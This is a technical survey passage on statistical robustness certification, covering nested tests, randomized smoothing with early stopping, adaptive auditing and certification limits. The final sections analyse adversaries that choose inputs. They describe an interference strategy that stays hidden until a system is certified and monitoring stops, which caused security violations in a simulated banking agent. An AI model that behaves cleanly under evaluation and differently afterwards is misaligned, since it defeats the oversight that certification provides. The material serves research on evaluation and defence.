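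The tester can avoid assuming constant error rates by rechecking a random subset of the labels, using a much larger sample of pictures for each. For a perturbation, let F be the label from the original sample and Y the label from the larger one, each 1 for harmless and 0 for adversarial. The mean of Y is the mean of F plus the mean of Y − F. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a fixed-sample estimator of this kind, and *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for each of the two means, so the tester can stop at any time.

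Suppose the tester audits each label with probability 10%. Each audited perturbation adds (Y − F)/0.1 to the total correction, where F is the initial label and Y is the audited one, and each unaudited perturbation adds 0. This makes the correction right on average. If 176 of 200 initial labels are harmless and audits find one of these wrong, the correction is −10/200, and the estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.83. Since one audited label can move the estimate by five percentage points, rare audits produce wide intervals. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reduces the number of audits by choosing the labels whose correction could affect the final score most. In its experiments on fixed datasets, this usually required far fewer audits than other methods that allow stopping at any time.

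### Nested tests in model checking

Statistical model checking met the problem earlier, with properties such as "with probability at least 0.8, the system reaches a state from which it recovers with probability at least 0.9". One simulated run can't show whether the inner property holds, so the checker needs an inner test for each run. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, give a theorem by Younes for this case. If the indifference zone for R runs from r₀ to r₁, the outer test has to separate these two shares of positive labels:

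- at most 1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − m), if R is at most r₀;
- at least r₁(1 − a), if R is at least r₁.

(A misplaced bracket in the survey changes the first of these.) The inner errors thus shrink the zone from both sides. For r₀ = 0.80 and r₁ = 0.90, ProTIP's error rates give limits of 0.86 and 0.855. The lower limit now exceeds the upper one, so no number of perturbations can guarantee both outer error rates. With inner errors of 1% each, the limits are 0.802 and 0.891, and most of the zone remains.

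Legay and Delahaye warn that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of nested tests. If each level takes 100 runs, two levels take 10,000 and three take a million. The theorem also requires that the future of a run depend only on its current state, so that the inner test can restart from there. An image generator meets this condition because it starts each picture afresh from the prompt. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (2022) applies similar rules to formulas with several levels, calculating the errors from the innermost test outwards.

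### Splitting a fixed picture budget

More pictures per label reduce the inner errors but leave fewer labels for the outer test. The best split depends on the distance between the expected share of harmless labels and the outer target. With the target raised to allow for misses, this distance is

(R − b)(1 − m) − R · a.

For R = 0.90 and b = 0.80, it equals 0.1(1 − m) − 0.9a. A percentage point of false alarms reduces it nine times as much as a percentage point of misses, because false alarms affect the 90% of perturbations that are harmless.

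The table shows ways to split a budget of 20,000 pictures. It assumes that harmless typos have no effect, that adversarial ones lower the score by half a standard deviation, and that both levels use a single planned test with fresh originals for each typo. The last column gives the approximate chance of certifying the model at the 5% level.

| False alarms | Misses | Pictures per label | Labels | Outer target | Expected share at R = 0.90 | Chance of a certificate |
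|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 75 | 265 | 0.860 | 0.885 | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 173 | 115 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 38% |
| 1% | 30% | 130 | 153 | 0.860 | 0.921 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 209 | 95 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 66% |
| 1% | 5% | 252 | 79 | 0.810 | 0.896 | 65% |
| 1% | 1% | 346 | 57 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 53% |

The best of these splits keeps ProTIP's miss rate and cuts false alarms to 1%. It uses nearly twice as many pictures per label but still more than doubles the chance of a certificate. Cutting the miss rate as well uses pictures that would be more useful in the outer test.

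Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing a. If every harmless typo caused a false alarm exactly 5% of the time, an outer target of 0.82 would be enough, and the design in the first row would succeed about 91% of the time.

### One set of originals for every typo

The outer test needs independent labels. If the tester compares every typo with the same pictures from the original prompt, an unusually good or bad set of those pictures biases all the labels in the same direction.

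Zhang and colleagues describe a single set of scores for the original prompt. They don't make clear, in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, whether ProTIP generates a new set for each typo. For one prompt, a surprisingly high share of tests stopped for futility at the first look, which gives some reason to suspect that ProTIP does not.

The effect could be large. With 38 pictures per prompt and ProTIP's error rates, a single test misses 23% of typos that lower the score by half a standard deviation if the shared originals' average score equals the true mean, but 60% if that average is one standard error too low. For a model with R = 0.70, the share of typos labelled harmless would exceed the raised target of 0.86 for about one set of originals in five. Drawing more typos would not help, because the outer test would only measure the wrong share more precisely.

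Using fresh originals for each typo removes the dependence, but sharing one large set across typos removes most of it and requires far fewer pictures. With 1,000 originals and 20 pictures per typo, the miss rate rises only from 28% to 33% if the originals score one standard error low.

### Many prompts, many certificates

Zhang and colleagues ran ProTIP on 107 prompts. Suppose R is just below the target for all of them, and a tester runs a separate test on each, with a 5% chance of falsely certifying it. The tester will issue about five false certificates on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of issuing at least one is 99.6%.

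A Bonferroni correction gives each prompt an error level of 0.05/107, or 0.00047. The chance of any false certificate is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With correct labels and no adversarial draws, the correction raises the number of draws needed per prompt from 146 to 212 for the adaptive Hoeffding interval and from 20 to 45 for the betting mixture.

A tester who can accept a few false certificates may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of issued certificates that are false. The wealth from a betting test makes this rate easy to control. With K prompts, the tester certifies the k prompts with the most wealth, choosing the largest k for which each of them has a wealth of at least K/(kδ). Each false certificate then adds 1/k to the false share, and 1/k is at most δ/K times that prompt's wealth. A prompt that misses the target has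 an average wealth of at most 1, so over K prompts the expected false share is at most δ. For 50 of the 107 prompts to qualify, each of the 50 needs a wealth of at least 42.8, which takes 25 harmless draws.

The claim that all 107 prompts meet the target needs no correction for multiple testing if the tester makes it only when every prompt passes. If the claim is false, at least one prompt misses the target, and that prompt had at most a 5% chance of passing. Legay and Delahaye give this result for combined properties. They also state that the chance of wrongly rejecting a true combination is the smallest of the individual chances, which can't be right in general, since a mistake on any one prompt is enough to reject the combination. If all 107 prompts meet the target and each passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, they all pass only 0.4% of the time.

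The 5% error rate doesn't need to be divided among the labels within one certificate. If all 400 typos for a prompt are harmless, the inner test still flags about 20 of them, but the outer test needs only the rate of such errors. Dividing 5% by 400 would make each inner test much stricter, so the tester would have to generate more pictures or miss more harmful typos.

A tester who cares only about average performance can draw a new prompt with each typo and issue one certificate for the whole population of prompts. This avoids the correction for multiplicity, but a model would also average 0.80 if it failed on a fifth of the prompts under every typo and passed on the rest.

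## Certifying a safe radius by sampling: early stopping in randomized smoothing

A certificate that R is at least 0.8 allows up to a fifth of all perturbations to break the output. Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of sample to prove the stronger claim that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. To get this guarantee, the user must replace the original classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of each input. Testers often draw 100,000 copies per input, but early stopping can reduce the average to a few thousand or fewer.

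### A majority vote under noise

Let h be the original classifier, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h gives most often when Gaussian noise changes the input:

g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr(h(x + Z) = c).

Each component of Z is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A label's vote share is its probability. Let p_A be the vote share of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. If h also gives the winning label to the unchanged input, p_A is the probabilistic robustness R for Gaussian perturbations.

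Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that g gives the same label to every input closer to x than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, testers usually use the simpler radius r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive when p_A is above one half.

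The proof bounds how far the vote share can fall when the input shifts by v. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with the input, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if v is short compared with σ. The vote share falls most when the base classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to v. It then drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as v is shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

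If σ is 0.5 and a sample gives a lower bound of 0.8 on the vote share, the radius is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.5 · 0.842, or 0.42. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.42 could alter one of them by 0.42 or all of them by 0.0076, about two of the 255 brightness steps. The noise is much larger, with a typical length of about 28.

The two-share formula can still certify a radius when the top vote share is below one half, whereas the simpler formula cannot, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. With vote shares of 0.45 and 0.20, for example, it gives a radius of 0.36σ. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Voráček with σ = 1, the two-share formula raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61, even though the tester had to divide the error probability between two bounds.

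### What is statistical and what is worst-case

The vote share is the only quantity estimated by sampling. The sample gives a lower bound that exceeds the true share with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is correct, the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same for every perturbation within the radius, including one that an attacker chose.

The guarantee applies to g, not to the base classifier h, which may still change its label after a tiny perturbation. A company that certifies g and then deploys h therefore has no guarantee. Using g also takes sampling, because nobody can compute the exact vote shares. At the edge of the certified ball, the vote share may be barely above one half, and a vote of 100 copies could return the wrong label almost half the time. In the example, the share halfway to the edge is still at least 0.66, so a vote of 100 copies almost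 always returns the right label.

A stable label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g labels correctly and for which the method certifies the chosen radius.

### 100,000 votes for a yes/no question

The standard procedure, CERTIFY, draws about 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate label. It then draws n fresh copies and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the candidate's vote share. The second sample has to be fresh because the winning label's vote share in the first sample tends to overestimate its true share. The usual settings are n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE*, from the published time per image, that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics card.

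Often the user only wants to know whether one radius r can be certified. This is a threshold test with target b = Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the vote share has to be at least 0.69. The table shows roughly how many draws a betting test needs at α = 0.001 if the guessed vote share matches the true one.

| True vote share | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 33 |
| 0.80 | 230 |
| 0.70 | 40,000 |

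Only inputs whose true share is close to the target need a sample near 100,000. For the others, as Voráček explains, a fixed sample of that size makes the Type II error far smaller than necessary. If the true share is 0.5 and the target is 0.4, the chance that the average of 1,000 draws falls on the wrong side of the target is about two in a billion. An input that clearly falls short of the target may need only ten draws.

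### CertifyADP's stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, turned CERTIFY into a staged test called CertifyADP. The tester chooses the radius r, the number of stages s, a growing sample size for each stage, and two error probabilities, α and β. The procedure is:

1. Draw a small sample and take the most common label as the candidate.
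2. Draw the first stage's sample and compute a lower bound on the candidate's vote share with error probability α/s. If the bound is at least Φ(r/σ), certify the radius.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound with error probability β/(s − 1). If it is below Φ(r/σ), abstain.
4. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next stage's larger, fresh sample. If the last stage does not certify the radius, abstain.

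Step 2 is an efficacy rule, and step 3 is a non-binding futility rule with a total error probability of β. g may be stable at radius r even if the vote share is below the target, because the formula gives only a lower bound on the true safe distance.

CertifyADP is simpler than a group sequential test. It divides α equally among the stages instead of using a spending function, and each stage uses only its own draws. Discarding the earlier draws loses little because each stage is about ten times as large as the one before.

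With r = σ = 0.25, the target is Φ(1) = 0.841. Suppose the test uses α = β = 0.001 and stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. The first stage certifies the radius if at least 96 of the 100 votes go to the candidate, and abstains if at most 70 do. A single planned test of 100 draws would require 95, so correcting for four stages raises the threshold by one vote. The second stage certifies at about 880 votes out of 1,000 and abstains at about 800. The first stage certifies an input with a true vote share of 0.98 about 95% of the time, and abstains on one with a share of 0.60 about 98% of the time.

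The last stage has 120,000 draws because its error level is stricter. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius that CERTIFY can reach. Reaching the same radius at level α/s takes n · (1 + ln s / ln(1/α)) draws, which is 1.2n here.

Horváth and colleagues tested this design on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25. The table gives the percentage of inputs that finished at each stage and the savings compared with CERTIFY at 100,000 draws. Consistency training rewards a network for giving similar predictions under different noise.

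| Radius and training | 100 draws | 1,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 | Reduction in draws | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, Gaussian noise | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20.4-fold | 21.2-fold |
| 0.25, consistency | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 33.9-fold | 34.7-fold |
| 0.75, Gaussian noise | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 5.9-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 0.75, consistency | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 5.3-fold | 5.4-fold |

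In the first row, the 3% of inputs that reached the last stage used about 80% of all draws. The small early stages also matter. With only two stages, of 1,000 and 110,000 draws, the reduction in that setting was 10.3-fold.

At a radius of 0.75, the first two stages can only abstain, because even if every vote agrees, 100 draws support a radius of at most 0.35 and 1,000 draws support at most 0.60. Every certificate at this radius therefore comes from the third or fourth stage.

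The savings were largest for an ensemble that averages the scores of ten networks before each vote. For a radius of 0.25, CertifyADP reduced the draws 55-fold and the time 67-fold, with no loss of certified accuracy. Part of the time saving comes from a separate shortcut that skips the other five networks when the first five agree. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, the draws fell 6.4-fold and the time 12.3-fold.

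### Certification with a confidence sequence

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence for the vote share. The tester certifies the radius when the lower end of the interval rises above Φ(r/σ), abstains when the upper end drops below it, and otherwise keeps drawing. In the betting version, the guess for the next vote is (H + ½)/(t + 1), where H is the candidate's number of votes in the first t draws. The wealth depends only on H and t, so a program can calculate the required vote counts before the test starts.

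The next table gives the average number of draws per input on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, for one network and a retrained version of it. The union-bound method computes exact intervals at increasing sample sizes.

| Radius | Network | CertifyADP | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Original | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 0.5 | Retrained | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | Original | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
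| 1.25 | Retrained | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| 2 | Original | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| 2 | Retrained | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed 40% to 73% fewer draws than CertifyADP on the original network, but only 17% to 47% fewer on the retrained one. The saving depends on how many inputs lie near the target, so neither range reliably predicts the saving on another model. On the original network, the average time per input fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at radius 0.5 and from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds at radius 2. The radius is fixed in advance, so these savings do not reduce it.

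Voráček calls CertifyADP only a heuristic. Its choice of stage sizes is heuristic, but Horváth and colleagues prove its error guarantee. Two other criticisms are stronger. Dividing α equally among the stages makes the small stages stricter than they need to be, and an input that remains undecided after the last stage gets no answer even if the tester is willing to continue sampling.

Voráček also improves the interval for a fixed sample. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the Clopper–Pearson bound usually errs less often than α allows. The improved version uses the remaining allowance by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. If all n votes agree, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With 100 votes, α = 0.001 and W = ½, the radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. However, two testers with identical votes can report different radii. If W is below α, which happens once in a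 thousand tests, unanimous votes give an infinite radius. The error guarantee allows for this, but a user may find such a certificate hard to accept.

### When the goal is the largest radius

Early stopping saves fewer draws when the user wants the largest certifiable radius for each input. Each additional draw then tends to raise the lower bound slightly, so sampling has no definite stopping point.

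*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the tester set a maximum loss of radius compared with a full sample. A small pilot sample gives a rough interval for the vote share. A precomputed table then gives the smallest sample size that keeps the loss within the limit at both ends of that interval. On ImageNet with σ = 1 and a maximum loss of 0.05, certification took 250 minutes instead of 962. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every input got the same reduced sample size for the same total time.

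This method gives more draws to inputs with high vote shares, which are the easiest to certify when the radius is fixed and moderate. In an example by Chen and colleagues, an input with a share of 0.51 gets 35,000 draws and one with a share of 0.99 gets 65,000. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, an error of one standard error in the share changes the radius about three times as much at 0.99 as at 0.51 for the same number of draws.

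The final bound reuses the pilot draws, which helped set the sample size, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not strictly cover this reuse. The tester can fix this by leaving the pilot draws out of the final count, or by using a confidence sequence and stopping when the interval is narrow enough. Voráček tried the second option on CIFAR-10. His betting-based confidence sequence took about 47,000 draws per input to reach a width of 0.02 and about 200,000 to reach 0.01, while the method of Horváth and colleagues took 95,000 and 769,000.

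Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, keeps the sample small and fixed and tries to certify a larger radius from it. The usual approach bounds the top two vote shares separately and divides the allowed error probability, α, between them, whereas Liang bounds their difference directly. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 77.4% to 78.0% at a radius of 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. The same table gives 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the usual approach certifies nothing. That constant 53.8% is implausible, because a finite sample limits the radius that any valid method can certify, even when the votes are unanimous. For 100 votes and α = 0.001, not dividing α raises that limit only from 1.45σ to 1.50σ.

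RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, avoids sampling when it certifies a new image. They train a second network to predict the vote share from the clean image. They then compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images and choose an amount to subtract so that most predictions are no longer too high. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs on noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 70.88% to 70.26%, and the largest drop across four data sets was 0.84 percentage points. Two adaptive sampling methods in the same comparison still needed 5,883 and 7,281 runs per image on CIFAR-10, so early stopping saves little when the goal is a precise radius. Preparing the second network takes so much computation that RRISE must certify about 200,000 images before it uses less in total than these adaptive methods.

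RRISE also gives a weaker guarantee than CERTIFY, because it limits the average error probability over new images from the same population, whereas CERTIFY limits it for each image. RRISE could fail much more often on one kind of image if it fails less often on others. The main comparison sets the error level at 25% for all methods instead of the usual 0.1%.

### Votes on generated answers

A model that writes text has no fixed set of labels to vote on. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having a second model classify each answer. They tested LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images, on harmful requests accompanied by a picture. They added noise to the picture, and the second model labelled each answer harmful or harmless. The certificate covers changes to the picture but not to the text of the request. It applies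 to the majority label, so a single answer from the original model can still be harmful.

Each vote now requires a whole generated answer, which makes the sample size more important. Seferis and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the share of the ideal radius that n draws preserve on average:

1 − 1.64 · z/√n, with z = 3.29 for α = 0.001.

The rule assumes that nearly all inputs have vote shares above 0.7. It gives 46% for 100 draws and 95% for 10,000, so the smaller sample should certify about half the radius of the larger one. The experimental results matched this prediction. Losing half the radius is substantial, although the abstract describes using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as causing "minimal loss". Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15%. On four graphics cards, 100 draws took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. For one request, most answers were harmful, and a few draws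 would have been enough to stop for futility.

The judge can make mistakes, as ProTIP's inner test can. Seferis and colleagues prove that ignoring these mistakes is safe if the judge's error rate is below one half and is the same for harmless and harmful answers. If the rates differ, the certificate can be wrong. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 58% of all answers harmless, and a large enough sample will certify that most answers are harmless when only 40% are.

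### Why large radii remain costly

Proving that a vote share is close to 1 takes many draws under any stopping rule. Even if every vote agrees, a test that relies on the votes alone needs n draws, with n large enough that bⁿ ≤ α, where b is the required vote share. The table gives the smallest possible number of draws for α = 0.001.

| Radius | Vote share required | Fewest draws, all votes agreeing |
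|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.841 | 40 |
| 2σ | 0.977 | 301 |
| 3σ | 0.99865 | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 0.99997 | 218,000 |

With 100,000 draws, the largest possible radius is 3.81σ. A real input also produces some votes for other labels, which raises the number further.

Adding more noise reduces the number of draws needed to certify a given radius. A radius of 1 takes at least 218,000 draws when σ is 0.25, because it equals 4σ, but at least 301 when σ is 0.5, because it equals 2σ. However, the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images. In the experiments by Horváth and colleagues, networks trained with Gaussian noise had a certified accuracy at radius 0.25 of 60.0% when σ was 0.25 and 54.2% when σ was 0.5. At radius 0.75, the larger σ had the higher certified accuracy, 32.4% compared with 30.2%.

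A better base classifier can increase the certified radius more than a larger sample can. Horváth and colleagues modelled an input near the decision boundary, with one network and 1,000 draws as the baseline. Taking 50 times as many draws raised the expected certified radius by 28%, while using an ensemble of 50 networks, which takes the same number of network runs, raised it by 191%.

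## Chosen inputs, attackers and rare failures

Every certificate for R relies on the tester drawing perturbations independently from the stated distribution P. Attackers and auditors looking for weak spots don't sample this way. Even a faithful sample from P is of little use if failures are so rare that no sample of practical size contains one.

### When the real distribution differs from P

If users meet perturbations from a distribution Q that gives no perturbation more than c times its probability under P, the adversarial share under Q is at most c · (1 − R). With R certified to be at least 0.8, up to 40% of the perturbations may break the output at c = 2, and at c = 5 the bound reaches 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Certifying that R is at least 0.999 limits the adversarial share to 1% even at c = 10.

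P therefore has to resemble the process that produces the errors. The definition of probabilistic robustness that Mu and Lim examine uses a uniform distribution over all inputs within a given distance, which is convenient, but few real cameras or keyboards produce errors that way. Even the size of the perturbations can change the conclusion. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measured a digit classifier during training to withstand small pixel changes. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds.

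If P does match the source of the errors and nobody chooses them, R is the right thing to measure. Zhang and colleagues defend their PRoA method by citing ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, which accepts that some risk remains after every protective measure. They compare a classifier to a wireless network, which loses a few messages to noise and collisions even when its hardware works properly. Engineers tolerate these losses if they are rare enough. Typing errors and sensor noise are similar, in that how much a harmful typo matters depends only on how often it occurs and how much damage it does.

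### An auditor who chooses the next test

A confidence sequence lets an auditor choose when to stop, but not which perturbations to draw, even if swapped letters seem to do more harm than other typos and the auditor naturally wants to test more of them. An auditor who instead tests more of the typos that the model handles easily could certify a model that misses the target, because each draw is then more likely to be harmless than R implies.

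The auditor can correct for choosing inputs by recording the probability of each choice and weighting the labels accordingly. If the auditor draws swaps three times as often as P does, each swap's label gets a weight of one third. The weighted label has mean R at every draw, whatever the earlier results, so the tester can still bet on its mean. *CELEUS* (2026) has a similar aim for language models. It constructs intervals for a model's average loss that remain valid at every stopping time, and uses a predictor of the loss to help choose which items to label.

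*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a claim that lets the auditor choose freely among groups. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold q. The null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. For typos and q = 0.8, this means that every group with at least 5% of the probability under P has a harmless share of at least 0.8.

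At each step the auditor picks a group, draws one typo from it at random and bets that it will be adversarial. With a guess of 0.5 for the harmless share, an adversarial label multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a harmless one by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the null hypothesis is true, every group has a harmless share of at least 0.8, so the average factor is at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks. The wealth then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the groups and decides when to stop. In a group whose true harmless share is 0.5, the wealth takes about 13 draws to reach 20, ignoring any overshoot past 20.

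The draw within the group has to be random, because even a model that meets the threshold in every large group fails on some inputs. An auditor who could pick those inputs one by one would reject any imperfect model. One appendix describes an auditor that usually labels the one question with the lowest predicted accuracy, a narrower choice than the theory allows. This does no harm in that simulation, because when the model has no failure mode, every question has at least the required chance of a correct answer.

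An auditor usually needs some time to find a weak group, and early bets on strong groups reduce the auditor's wealth. After 30 draws from a group with a harmless share of 0.9, the wealth in the example would typically have fallen by a factor of about 20,000, and the auditor would need about 58 draws from the weak group to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor divide the stake among bets that start at different draws. A bet that holds 1% of the stake and starts at draw 31 needs only about 34 draws from the weak group to bring the wealth to 20.

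### Passing an audit

Failing to find a failure mode doesn't show that none exists, so Zhou and colleagues add a second null hypothesis, that after at most m tests, every group the auditor picks will be a failure mode. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can reject it before test m with a probability above α, because the auditor might still find the failure mode at test m. The second bet therefore starts at test m. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so each can be tested at the full 5% level.

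A pass shows only that at least one group chosen from test m onwards met the threshold. A careless auditor will easily produce such groups even if the model has a failure mode. If the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows, and a pass then implies robustness. But nobody can verify from the audit's results that the strategy has this property.

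The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated answers. The threshold was 0.85, and a failure mode lowered the accuracy on chemistry questions to between 0.25 and 0.77, depending on the setting. Each setting had 100 simulated audits, and each audit could label up to 250 questions, with m = 40. The adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks after every label to predict which questions the model would get wrong. It found failure modes far more often than auditors with a fixed plan, who missed them in many audits and passed the models. An auditor who knew the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 labels.

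A second experiment audited a real language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a threshold of 0.83, the system is accurate enough on average but still has failure modes. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency. Each category contains 3.6% of the comparisons, so a failure mode that covers at least 5% of them must span more than one category.

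### Stopping early with language models

Stopping early also saves effort in language-model testing, because each answer may need an expert's judgement. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, sequential tests may stop when a score is precise enough, when one model is clearly better than another, or when only one candidate for the best model remains. The savings depend on how hard the comparison is. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that repeated checks add some computation, but that the evaluation time saved often outweighs it.

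Test items may also depend on each other, which can make the error level wrong. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) tests whether models that read images understand price charts. It scores each pair of charts 1 if the model's answers differ in the right direction, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and bets against an average score of ½. Pairs from the same stretch of prices are related, so a correct answer on one can make a correct answer on the next more likely. Shuffling the pairs doesn't remove this dependence, so the valid version of the test treats all pairs from the same stretch as a single observation.

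Other work applies sequential tests to a model's own reasoning. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, run two e-processes on a signal measured after each chunk of reasoning. One compares the signal with its slow trend to determine when to commit to an answer, and the other tracks the signal's direction of change to determine when to abstain. The method's trade-off between accuracy and length matched or beat that of rules tuned on separate data. Its error bound limits false alarms about the signal but not wrong answers, which can occur even when the signal is steady.

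### An attacker who chooses the input

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely typos and exactly one of them breaks the output. Then R is 0.999, and a certificate that R is at least 0.8 is correct. A user who mistypes at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad result, but an attacker who knows the harmful typo can enter it and succeed every time. An attacker who doesn't know it needs about 500 attempts on average to find it and can then reuse it. The attacker's distribution gives this typo 1,000 times its probability under P, so the bound c · (1 − R) allows a failure rate of 100%.

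The gap can be much wider for images. A classifier might add up 3,072 pixel values with equal weight and change its label when the total moves far enough. If each pixel changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the changes cancel out. The largest possible change in the total is 96 times the standard deviation of a random change. If the label changes at 10 standard deviations, a random perturbation succeeds with probability below 10⁻²¹, which is too rare for any feasible random sample to detect. But an attacker can change the label by moving every pixel in the same direction by little more than a tenth of ε.

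Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more than how often adversarial examples occur. Randomized smoothing can certify such a distance, but only for small changes to the input and only for the smoothed classifier.

### Testing while an adversary interferes

A sequential test can tolerate an adversary whose influence has known limits. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) study how to test which of two sets of distributions the observations come from. An adversary sees all earlier observations and picks the distribution of the next one from the correct set.

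For yes/no labels, suppose the chance of a harmless draw stays between 0.90 and 0.99 for a good model and between 0.01 and 0.80 for a bad one. Wald's test of 0.90 against 0.80, the closest values in the two ranges, keeps its error bounds. A harmless draw multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.125 and an adversarial one by 0.5. If the next draw is harmless with probability r, the average factor is 0.5 + 0.625r, which is at most 1 whenever r is at most 0.8, as it is for a bad model. The test requires only a limit on the conditional chance of a harmless draw at each step, so that chance may vary from draw to draw and depend on earlier draws.

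With more than two possible outcomes, the closest pair of distributions can depend on which hypothesis is true, because relative entropy isn't symmetric. In that case, Modak and colleagues track two likelihood ratios, one for each closest pair. They prove that the error probabilities fall exponentially with the average number of draws, at rates set by the relative entropies of those pairs. So an adaptive adversary gains nothing in the long run over one that always uses the closest pair. For 0.90 and 0.80, reducing the probability of a false certificate tenfold takes about 63 more draws on average.

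This theory assumes that the adversary stays within one hypothesis for the whole test. It doesn't cover an adversary that waits until the test is over before interfering with a good model.

### What clean runs can and cannot bound

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an adversary that interferes only after a system has been certified. The evaluator observes a series of runs, issues an irrevocable certificate and stops monitoring. Until the certificate is issued, the results have exactly the same distribution as those of a clean system, so no statistical method can tell the two systems apart.

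Let p be the failure rate of the clean system and v the rate under interference. If the evaluator certifies clean systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and certification allows H uses without inspection, the adversary can cause an expected number of additional failures of at least

H · (v − p) · (1 − γ).

With p = 0.2, v = 0.9, H = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, this is 665. The certificate's error level still holds, because it limits only the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate was too high during the test. A stricter test narrows the claim about the test period but leaves the bound unchanged, as long as clean systems still pass equally often. It can also take far more runs. For one simulated robot task with a reference failure rate of 0.45, excluding a rate of 0.46 would take about 22,942 runs on average, compared with the 40 available.

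In one experiment, Singh continued each of 48 certified histories of a software agent doing simulated banking tasks twice, for four tasks with interference and four without. With interference, 96 of 192 tasks ended in a security violation. Without it, none of 191 did, and one run timed out. Counting the timeout as a violation, interference caused 1.98 additional violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

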